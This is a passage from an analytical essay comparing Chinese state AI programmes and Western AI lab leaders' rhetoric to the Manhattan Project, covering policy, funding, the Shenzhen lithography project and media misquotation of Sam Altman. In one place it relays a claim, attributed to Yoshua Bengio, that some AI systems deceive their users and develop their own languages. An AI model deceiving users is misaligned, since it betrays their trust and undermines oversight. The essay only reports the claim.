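On 6 September 2022 Xi chaired the meeting of a party reform commission that adopted the main document on the new system. Only excerpts are public. They define the system as a way of organising work on core technologies and bottlenecks, and describe its new feature as "better integration between a proactive government and an efficient market". According to Chinese analysts cited by Cheung, the state usually handed a project to one research organisation under the old system, whereas teams from several industries are now supposed to compete for it. Market money is also meant to cover part of the cost.

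Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that officials at the same meeting called for an authoritative command system under the party's central leadership, but also for companies to be the main force in innovation. These aims are hard to combine, because a company that leads innovation must be free to decide that the party's target is a bad investment.

### How it works, step by step

Most details of how the system is organised are secret, so Naughton and colleagues pieced their description together from scattered Chinese sources. One of those sources, the scholar Changhai Zhu, faced the same secrecy and used the American Moon landing to illustrate how a government can act as general contractor.

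Xi and the Central Committee choose the broad fields through party congress reports and five-year plans. Below them, the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in March 2023, decides on national research tasks and major projects. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and materials scientist who spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. The science ministry acts as the commission's secretariat. Unlike the coordinating groups it replaced, the commission can issue orders in its own name, though Xi keeps the final say.

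The target is usually a finished product that someone will use, though it can be a technical achievement. Officials sometimes publish a technical problem and invite any company, institute or individual to propose a solution. In some cases they also ask which problems deserve attention. Local governments have asked citizens to help identify bottleneck technologies, with what Naughton and colleagues call "an almost comic effect". Zhou Enlai probably would not have consulted the public about the goals of the nuclear weapons program.

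Next, the government appoints a lead organisation, most often a state-owned company or research institute, and gathers a consortium around it. The lead organisation is responsible for meeting the target. It can bring in national laboratories, universities and private firms, and contract out parts of the work. The government also changes the incentives: it rewards research institutes for meeting technical goals and passing on their results, and gives less weight to academic papers.

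One such consortium makes gallium nitride devices, which handle high power and high frequencies and have uses in 5G base stations and weapons. A state electronics group's research centre leads it. It has 21 participants, including 11 companies, only two of which are private. Cheung counts about two dozen elite consortia at the central government level, including one for computing networks. Provinces and cities have thousands of looser ones.

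Ministries pay for research on these projects, state investment funds buy shares in companies, banks lend, local governments provide sites and subsidies, and private investors can also put in money. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) reports that at about the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government announced a national AI investment fund of some 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and the Bank of China promised up to $134 billion in loans for the AI industry. Although the loans sound closer to the scale of the Manhattan Project than the fund does, companies have to repay them, whereas Roosevelt's government paid for the bomb outright. The bank may also be counting loans it would have made anyway.

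### The 2017 plan and the national champions

AlphaGo may have hastened the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, but did not start it. The plan set goals for three dates, which DigiChina translates as follows:

| Year | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
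| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Officials can check whether the money targets have been met, but the result depends on which companies they count as part of the AI industry. The goals for China's position, like Britain's wish to lead the AI revolution, mostly just state a rank to reach. The drafters were more precise about what China lacked: original results in theory and algorithms, high-end chips and enough first-rate researchers.

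The plan combined the two halves of the new whole-nation system. Its principles included using socialism's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings and letting the market dominate, with companies choosing the technical route. It covered fields as varied as medicine, farming, courts, pensions, policing and defence.

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote within two weeks of the release that the plan "is not a moonshot". In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, he compared it to a list of wishes for Santa, with little explanation of how to fulfil them except by spending money. He suspected that some phrases were included only to please rival departments. But he warned against dismissing the document, because Chinese officials put political capital behind such plans and money follows. In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham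 Webster traced the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. They expected private companies to lead China's AI, since they had the data and could pay for the talent. They thought China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of a government plan.

That November the ministry assigned four companies to build national AI platforms: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and in 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei. These arrangements were much looser than the consortia and left each company free to pursue its own business.

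The choices are a test of whether officials can pick winners. The ministry identified companies that would matter, but they were already among the largest in the country, and it did not foresee which kind of AI would matter most. Alibaba is now best known in AI for its Qwen language models rather than for managing traffic, and DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023, was never on the list.

### Chips, applications and AGI

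Xi gave his fullest recent statement on AI on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership. The session was the first on the subject since October 2018. Business Recorder quotes him as telling the members, "We must recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts". He wanted China to use the new whole-nation system for AI, and he promised support through government purchasing, intellectual property, research and training. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the session's title as an instruction to officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi also called for laws on AI and monitoring of its risks.

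Only a summary of Xi's closing remarks is public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found the remarks familiar and thought China's approach to AI had been quite consistent since 2018. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the researcher Kristy Loke thought the session confirmed that Xi was still strongly committed to the whole-nation approach, and added that it acknowledges the market's role as well as the state's.

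Xi applied the mobilising language most specifically to hardware and the software beneath AI, calling for breakthroughs in high-end chips and foundational software (Cao, 2025, *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, China Daily). The party's Central Committee went further in its proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), adopted in October 2025. It called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. A crash programme suits these fields fairly well because China has a known gap, a foreign supplier can refuse to sell, and engineers can test the products.

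China's policy for applying AI is called "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* (2025) notes that Li's 2025 report reaffirmed the commitment, aiming to combine AI with China's manufacturing strength and huge market. In August 2025 the State Council set out the full policy, which calls for using AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It targets more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

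AI Plus resembles the programme that Chessen and Martell wanted for the United States, but it has the numerical targets and deadlines that their proposal lacked. However, a hospital can install an AI agent without improving care, so the adoption percentages could rise a long way before patients benefit. No commission can direct millions of companies and local offices the way Zhou's commission directed the bomb programme.

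AGI takes up much less space in Chinese policy. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as chatbots. The city of Beijing issued measures to support it soon afterwards. Both called for attention and resources but set no deadline for building a machine that matches people, and neither the 2017 goals nor Xi's 2025 remarks set one. The Chinese organisation best known for pursuing AGI openly is DeepSeek, a private company.

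China could be running an AGI project in secret. It hid a large chip project for years, so official silence is weak evidence that no AGI project exists. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which China is short of, and a secret project would have to take them from the companies that are visibly using them.

### DeepSeek and the Shenzhen laboratory

Some Americans who describe China's AI effort as a Manhattan Project do not mean a crash programme. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argue that the bomb came from decades of open science and government support for basic research rather than three years of frantic work. They think China is applying this lesson while the United States forgets it. They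 are right that the physics came before the project, but hardly anyone who uses the slogan "Manhattan Project" would recognise their reading of it as steady research budgets and a welcome for foreign scientists.

DeepSeek is evidence against the claim that Beijing is directing a national drive for the best AI models. The company grew out of a quantitative trading firm in Hangzhou. It bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before American export controls stopped such sales, and most of its staff had not studied abroad. Jimmy Goodrich, a Chinese technology specialist at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, calls it an outlier with "no strong connectivity to the government". He thinks it shows that some of China's best innovation can come from where the government least expects it. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, Alice Han goes further and describes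 the whole Chinese technology sector as largely privately led and funded.

Officials had noticed DeepSeek by the time it released R1. On the day of the release, about a week before the panic on Wall Street, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li. In February Xi met him along with other entrepreneurs. These meetings are good evidence that officials were interested in the company, but not that they had commissioned or paid for the model. Goodrich expected the interest to become a burden, because the party values stability above all and might slow DeepSeek down if AI began to threaten jobs.

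Comparing DeepSeek to the Manhattan Project makes sense only if someone in Beijing did something similar to what Groves did when he chose the sites, hired the contractors and set the schedule. One could argue that DeepSeek is a product of the new whole-nation system anyway, since the system is supposed to make use of private firms. But by that reasoning Beijing could claim every successful Chinese company, including those it ignored.

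Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. People with knowledge of the project described it as China's version of the Manhattan Project. EUV lithography machines print circuits onto silicon and are needed to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

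Their description fits in several respects. The government runs the project and wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the work think 2030 is more realistic. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Former ASML employees received identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with colleagues who already knew them. Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and managers keep them apart so that no team knows what the others are doing. This secrecy is much like that at the Manhattan Project's production sites, such as Oak Ridge, and fits the old whole-nation system better than the new one.

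The engineers in Shenzhen are copying a machine that already exists, whereas nobody had built an atomic bomb when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. ASML has been selling EUV machines for years, and some of the people who worked on them are now in the Shenzhen laboratory. About a hundred recent graduates there take apart parts of lithography machines and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project is certainly feasible and that only its timing is in doubt. The Soviet bomb project is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project, because it used stolen information to copy the American plutonium design and tested the result in 1949.

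The Chinese EUV machine must also meet a harder requirement than the bomb did, because it has to print vast numbers of chips reliably and at a bearable cost. So far it has produced none. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first EUV prototype, built in 2001, to commercial chips. The Chinese team can learn from ASML's mistakes, but it still struggles to obtain optical systems as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes.

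The Reuters report relies heavily on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. But its details are specific, and Reuters confirmed some of them with more than one person, so the prototype probably exists. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) applied the comparison to AI, but Reuters' sources had been describing a machine tool for making chips, which would go into phones and weapons as well as AI systems. Asia Times more accurately kept the comparison to the lithography effort. In December the American commission that recommended an AGI programme could reasonably have cited Shenzhen as proof that China can organise a secret crash effort, but not as proof that it has one for AGI.

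### Doubts about the system's efficiency

According to the Jamestown Foundation explainer, Beijing credits the new system with the first soft landing on the far side of the Moon, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. The first two are the kind of achievement one would expect after Apollo and the bomb, because the state chose the goal and was the main customer. The airliner, by contrast, has to win buyers in a competitive market, and it still uses engines from a Franco-American company.

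Naughton and colleagues think the 2023 reorganisation was a sensible attempt to limit the damage that campaigns do to research, provided one accepts that research should serve the party's immediate goals, which they do only reluctantly. They expect China to suffer heavily from putting security first, losing foreign collaborators and relying less on market incentives. The old system worked because it had a few overriding military aims, whereas the new one has scores of aims. Zhejiang province alone planned fifty consortia between 2023 and 2027. Officials still have to decide which projects can wait, and calling them all national priorities does not help them choose.

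Cheung is more impressed, and warns that the United States could lose its lead while it cuts its research budgets. His evidence is mixed. Chinese media reported that only 14 of the original 35 chokepoints remained in 2023, which is rapid progress if the count is right. But an assessment from the same year projected that China would still be behind in chips, operating systems and industrial software in 2030. Only a handful of China's big scientific facilities are world-class. Many scientists also resent the science ministry, where officials with limited expertise decide who gets funding.

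Some of the sharpest warnings come from China's own research bodies. Qin Wenbo, of the Shanghai Academy of Sciences, wants to prevent "excessive generalization" of the system. Li Zhe, at a science policy academy, says it suits some core technologies that the state needs for strategic reasons, but generally not products that firms develop to compete in a market, or basic research in which scientists explore freely. By Li's standard, the system is a reasonable way to build a lithography machine but a poor way to develop frontier AI, where companies compete hard for customers and researchers often do not know in advance which idea will work.

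## How AI lab leaders compare their work to the Manhattan Project

Unlike the engineers in the Shenzhen laboratory, the people who run the leading Western AI companies do not work on a government project, yet they have compared their work to the Manhattan Project for more than a decade. Sometimes they use the comparison to claim talent and ambition on a historic scale. At other times they use it to admit unease about what they are making, or to ask governments to supervise or support AI. Founders usually have quite different aims when they make the comparison to a possible backer than when they make it to a comedian's audience.

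### Scale and talent

In January 2014, before OpenAI existed, Google bought the London company DeepMind. The technology site Re/code reported that an unnamed early investor had likened DeepMind to a Manhattan Project for AI. The investor was praising the team and had an obvious interest in doing so.

In a newspaper profile from early 2016, which the Deccan Herald also ran, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, likened the company to both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project for the scale of its ambition and the quality of the people it was hiring. The reporter paraphrased the comparison, so his exact words are unknown. Hassabis said that in a typical year DeepMind might recruit the winner of Poland's Physics Olympiad and the author of France's top mathematics PhD. The company had grown from 50 people to almost 200 since its sale, while the Manhattan Project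 employed about 600 times as many at its peak. Hassabis said the only limit on DeepMind's growth was how many newcomers it could absorb without damaging its culture.

Hassabis also compared DeepMind's work to Apollo without mentioning the Manhattan Project. Falling Walls' *How Deep Learning Can Give Birth to General Artificial Intelligence*, the notice for a conference talk he gave, describes DeepMind as an organisation set up to create an "Apollo mission" for AI research. The name suits a company that wants to attract idealistic scientists, because Apollo, unlike the Manhattan Project, did not build a weapon. It suits DeepMind's goal less well, because Hassabis wanted to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", which has no clear point of completion as a Moon landing does.

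Sam Altman's best-known use of the phrase "Manhattan Project" was in a private email to Elon Musk in May 2015, when Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* transcribes the email from documents in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the staff would receive start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

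Altman got the backing he wanted from Musk. A month later he sent a fuller plan for a small elite team and a five-person leadership group that included both men. Musk agreed to all of it, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. OpenAI launched in December 2015.

The one idea Altman had taken from the Manhattan Project was to gather the best people before a rival did. He did not propose government money, military control or factories, and OpenAI at that stage was closer to an unusually well-paid research institute. In February 2016 he asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to a court document listed by Tech Emails. The $60 million total was about a five-hundredth of the bomb project's cost in comparable dollars, though Musk was only one donor.

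In 2019, Sam Altman told a journalist that the Manhattan Project was a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". Metz (2023) published the remark in The New York Times four years later, in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, and Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) reproduces it. The comparison of scale was wrong, since the $1 billion Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2019 was about a thirtieth of the Manhattan Project's cost. A reporter could not check the claim about ambition, and OpenAI had good reason to make it because it was looking for much more money.

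In January 2025, when Altman and President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate venture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown posted that it was on the scale of Apollo and the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP. His arithmetic was correct. Spread over the planned four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or slightly more than 0.4% of American GDP, which was the share each of the earlier programmes took in its most expensive year. But Brown was comparing announced spending with money the Treasury had spent. Musk, by then a competitor, responded to the announcement by saying the backers did not have the money.

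Six months later Altman described a visit to one of the company's new data centres, in Abilene, Texas, where about 5,000 people were building a facility that would draw roughly a gigawatt of electricity, with power plants on site. Altman and Hassabis were thinking of the scientists when they first used the Manhattan Project comparison, but it has since become a better description of the construction sites, because most of the project's budget also went on industrial plants.

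### Unease, and what Altman said to Theo Von

In the 2019 conversation Altman also paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying, "Technology happens because it is possible." Oppenheimer had said that scientists find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Altman applied the remark to building rather than discovery, and the history of the bomb does not support his version, since a bomb was possible for Germany too but only the American government decided to pay for one.

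Altman's version removes much of the responsibility for building AGI. If someone is going to build it anyway, as he had told Musk in 2015, the only remaining choice is who does it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, used to give a similar answer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. He would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer said this.

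That summer Kevin Roose, a reporter for the same newspaper, spent time at Anthropic and met employees who compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers, weighing the morality of their work as they continued it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they believed that having a careful company at the frontier was better than having none. Altman had made the same kind of argument to Musk, but in the founders' version OpenAI was one of the companies that a more careful one needed to match.

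The comparison that reached the largest audience came in July 2025, when Altman spoke to the comedian Theo Von on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). Von said that, according to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about its risks, some AI systems deceive their users and some were developing their own languages. Von asked how OpenAI curtailed such things. Altman answered that there are moments when scientists look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" His example was the team watching the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in 1945. He said that people working on AI have that feeling "in a very deep way".

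Altman did not mention GPT-5, OpenAI's forthcoming model, in that answer. Many news reports nevertheless told readers that he had compared GPT-5 to the Manhattan Project. They did so by joining remarks from different parts of the conversation:

| What the reports attached to GPT-5 | What Altman was talking about |
|---|---|
| It felt "very fast" | The previous few months in AI, after Von asked whether the field was moving too fast |
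| He felt nervous | The risk that governments, worried about bombs and bioweapons, would take surveillance too far |
| "No adults in the room" | His discovery as he grew up that nobody has a plan for everything |
| Testing it scared him | Feeling "useless" after the model answered an emailed question that he hadn't quite understood |
| "What have we done?" | AI researchers in general, in reply to the question about deceptive systems |

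The last two rows come closest to supporting the story. Altman described an uneasy moment with GPT-5 but said he quickly got over it and moved on to something else. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* embedded a Reddit post that ran the remarks together, and the article treated them as one statement about the model. Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* went further, quoting Altman in its headline as saying that the Manhattan Project "feels very fast, like there are no adults in the room". The American Bazaar quoted him as saying that he "sort of felt like it was the Manhattan project" and interpreted the line about adults as a complaint about missing regulation. Neither quotation appears in the machine-generated transcript, which may have individual words wrong but is unlikely to have replaced these sentences with other coherent ones.

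In Fortune, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) left out the Manhattan Project and said that Altman had justified the race by arguing that someone else would move quickly if OpenAI did not. That argument is not in the transcript, though it is close to what Altman wrote to Musk in 2015. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI to help with the first draft. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* quoted the remark correctly and included what Altman said next.

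He then said the transistor might be "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb". People discovered it, spent decades making it smaller and cheaper, and now hardly think about it. He expected AI to go the same way. This comparison suits OpenAI's purposes much better. The transistor came out of Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company, and changed the world mainly because businesses put it into products that people bought.

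The misreporting made Altman's remark sound like a warning about a particular product, when he was talking in more general terms about everyone working on AI. TechRadar unfairly complained that a comparison with the bomb was an odd way to sell "a sophisticated auto-complete". A better complaint is that Von asked a practical question about deceptive AI, and Altman described how scientists feel without explaining what OpenAI did about the problem. Such a confession also serves as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to make its inventors feel like the physicists at Trinity.

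### The effect of *Oppenheimer*

While promoting his film *Oppenheimer*, which opened in July 2023, Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers had told him they were having their own "Oppenheimer moment". New York magazine soon published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a profile in which Altman says that people are scared of AI and should be, and that he feels a moral responsibility to show up and answer their questions.

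The unnamed DeepMind investor, Hassabis and Altman had all made the comparison years before the film, and Metz's article came out four months before the premiere. Before 2023, lab leaders mostly invoked the Manhattan Project to describe a brilliant team with a huge ambition. After the film, a journalist who mentioned Oppenheimer could assume that readers would picture a man haunted by what he had made. It is hard to say how much Nolan's film caused this shift, because ChatGPT had come out eight months earlier and had given people other reasons to worry.

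Soon after *Oppenheimer* opened, Altman posted that he had hoped the film would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. Nolan's film focused on guilt rather than the scale and talent Altman had wanted to see. Two years later, when Von asked him about deceptive AI, Altman drew a comparison to the Trinity test, the film's central scene.

*Oppenheimer* also gives a misleading picture of how the bomb programme was organised. It stays mostly at Los Alamos and represents the output of Oak Ridge and Hanford with marbles that Oppenheimer drops into glass bowls. A viewer could easily conclude that the bomb depended on one tormented genius, and that the future of AI therefore depends on the character of a few chief executives. Their character does matter, but so do the investors, cloud companies and chipmakers they need to train a model.

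### Requests for oversight and support

Musk, who later founded his own AI company, compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue for regulation. At the SXSW festival in Austin in March 2018, shortly after leaving OpenAI's board, he said AI was far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. He argued that a public body should oversee AI, since nobody would let just anyone build warheads.

Altman's requests have changed more. In the 2015 email he promised that his Manhattan Project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. In May 2023 he and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect the most powerful AI projects and could restrict them. In May 2025 he told a Senate hearing that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI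 would be "disastrous" for America's lead, The American Bazaar reports. Two months later he told Von that there had to be some guardrails, but that one national approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the 2023 proposal concerned future superintelligence and explicitly exempted weaker systems, while the senators were discussing products for sale. Still, Altman became less keen on supervision as his models became more capable and his company more valuable, when the nuclear comparison should have made him more keen. Meanwhile, OpenAI was moving closer to the institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 it held a joint event with the Energy Department at the national laboratories.

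In early 2025 Hassabis said he favoured a more international approach, a "CERN for AGI" in which countries would collaborate on the hardest and riskiest research. He also wanted a monitoring body like the IAEA and some form of supervision involving many governments. CERN is a striking choice, since he had once compared his own company to the Manhattan Project. CERN publishes its results, belongs to its member states and has no product. Google has shown no sign of handing DeepMind over to a similar institution.

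Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws more on what came after the bomb than on the Manhattan Project itself. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a military lead in AI and then share its benefits with countries that support them. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to other countries. In January 2026, arguing for export controls, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. Both comparisons are about which governments should have the technology, though export controls would also slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

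Amodei's analogy between selling chips and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea is weaker than his analogy with Atoms for Peace. A chip is a component that most buyers would use for something harmless, while a nuclear weapon is a finished product with one use. The Atoms for Peace analogy is more apt than Amodei may have intended. The programme spread reactors and medical isotopes, but it also gave several countries training and equipment that later helped their weapons programmes. Powerful AI would be at least as hard to share for civilian purposes only.

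### Who decides how to use it

The comparison took on practical meaning in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Erik Torenberg (2026) uses Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* to argue against Anthropic. He starts from the scene in which Oppenheimer tells President Harry Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman answers that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg points out that neither man doubts that the government will decide what happens to the weapon. He writes that when the film ended, he did not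 think the great tragedy was letting the president have the bomb.

He then imagines a 1945 in which a private company called McBombalds has built the bomb and offers Truman conditional access. The company will demonstrate the weapon over the sea and deliver one with a kill switch that disarms it near cities. It keeps its own arsenal without that restriction, and its executives assure the president that they can be trusted. Torenberg thinks that if Amodei is right about how powerful AI is, this is roughly the present situation, and critics of the Pentagon have to explain why a company deserves more control than an elected government.

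Torenberg's question is fair, and Anthropic's employees cannot answer it just by feeling that their work is serious. A chief executive who tells the public that he may be building something as consequential as the bomb gives the state an excellent reason to want it. Torenberg's firm has its own reasons for making this argument, since it invests in defence companies and in Anthropic's competitors, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

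The McBombalds story has weaknesses, though. Truman had only one possible supplier, whereas the Pentagon had several, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days of the breakdown. Anthropic had also offered its models for most military work and withheld only two uses, a much narrower refusal than preventing a president from ending a war. The real Oppenheimer was also less squeamish than the fictional one. In June 1945, he and three other scientists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The idea of a demonstration came from the Franck Report. Its signatories had no kill switch or contract, and the government could ignore them.

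Torenberg also assumes that the government should own AI because it owned the bomb. That arrangement had critics at the time, including some inside the project, and he concedes that eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe do not prove it worked. But he is surely right that lab leaders' worry about what they are building does not settle who should control it.

### A project with shareholders

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind differ from the Manhattan Project on most of the five questions, starting with the goal. Von asked Altman what he was racing towards, and Altman said he had no finish line in mind. The closest he could suggest was the point when OpenAI would rather give its research computers to an AI researcher than to its human staff. This is a better milestone than "AGI", because the company would know when it had made that decision. But outsiders could not confirm it as easily as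 the explosion at Trinity, and Altman presented it as the start of a new era rather than the end of the job.

AI companies get their money from investors and customers. OpenAI sells subscriptions, most of them at $20 a month when Altman spoke to Von, and charges businesses for access to its models. It began as a nonprofit funded largely by Musk, who put in $38 million, and is now a commercial venture valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, which covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the shared mission for profit, but he lost the case. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar above its costs. But the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs, whereas AI companies keep what they make.

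Germany's defeat removed the original reason for the bomb, and officials could in principle have stopped the Manhattan Project then, though they didn't. A company that has sold shares on the promise of ever more capable models would find it much harder to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI firm were all heading towards stock market listings that could be among the largest ever. In 2026, some lab leaders called for a slower pace, but they can't bind their competitors, and their investors may object.

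AI companies' secrecy is at best a partial match for the Manhattan Project's, which Groves enforced strictly. The companies guard their model weights and training methods, but they also depend on publicity. Altman told Von that OpenAI releases its systems so that people can try them and judge for themselves.

AI labs have real rivals in the same race, whereas by 1944 the Manhattan Project no longer had one in Germany. Those rivals are also largely former colleagues. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, Musk started his own laboratory, and Von and Altman discussed Meta's attempts to hire researchers away. In 2015 Altman had hoped to gather many of the top 50 people in one organisation, but a private company can't stop its leaders from leaving to found rivals. A physicist who fell out with Groves could leave Los Alamos, as Joseph Rotblat did in 1944, but could not raise money and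 open a second bomb laboratory.

The lack of a state owner matters most for who controls the technology. In September 2017, during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a company, Sutskever emailed Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, he told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why the CEO title was so important to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. Oppenheimer and Groves also quarreled, but neither could have ended up owning the bomb, because both answered to a government.

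Despite these differences, the comparison still holds, mostly on the point that Martin and Halina had already accepted, that the people who build a technology may have little say in its use. Altman seemed to recognise this when he told Von about the morning he heard that the United States had bombed Iran. He said that however important people in AI think their work is, the strike was "what actual power looks like", and that his company did not have that power.

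## Manhattan Project language in Congress and its commissions

Congress controls the money and legal powers that a Manhattan Project for AI would need. Before 2024, members who proposed large sums for AI usually used other precedents. One exception was the House's Future of Defense Task Force, which Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, co-led. In September 2020 it said the United States had to win the AI race, "using the Manhattan Project as a model".

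The task force was using the capabilities meaning, applied to the armed forces, but its specific demand was much smaller. It wanted the Pentagon to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before funding any major weapons programme. This procurement rule might get more AI into weapons, but it would not produce more powerful AI or require a crash programme.

### Highways, schools and basic research

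In 2020 Senators Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, proposed spending $100 billion over five years on AI and other new technologies. They named their bill the Endless Frontier Act after Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. Bush had overseen early work on the atomic bomb, but his report asked the government to pay for basic research in peacetime. A heavily altered version of the bill became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act authorised large increases for the National Science Foundation, but Congress must approve the money separately each year and has provided much less.

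The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more influence on later AI proposals. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for it in March 2018, and Congress created it that August. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, had discussed Sputnik moments in 2017. But the commission's final report, published in March 2021, opens by describing the race for AI supremacy as "not like the space race to the moon" and questions whether even electricity is an adequate parallel.

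To justify the cost, Schmidt and Work recalled that President Eisenhower, a Republican who disliked deficits, had worked with a Democratic Congress to commit $10 billion to interstate highways. They also asked for a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law Congress passed in 1958 after Sputnik. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It did not ask for a Manhattan Project or make AGI the goal. Highways and schools were better precedents for the steady spending on many things at once that it wanted.

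At a Senate hearing with Sam Altman in May 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He raised the bomb as a warning about AI's consequences and was not proposing a programme, so none of the slogan's four meanings applies. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, used a different precedent from the 1940s when she said she wanted a "GI Bill" for AI, after the law that paid for veterans' education.

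In May 2024 Schumer and Young, together with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, published a roadmap for AI policy in the Senate. They adopted the commission's target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, roughly ten times what the government was spending. The money would support basic research, testing, chip design and "grand challenges", a term DARPA had adopted when it gave up on machine intelligence. The senators did not propose a crash programme. They asked Senate committees to define AGI better and to find out how likely and how dangerous it would be.

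### The recommendation of November 2024

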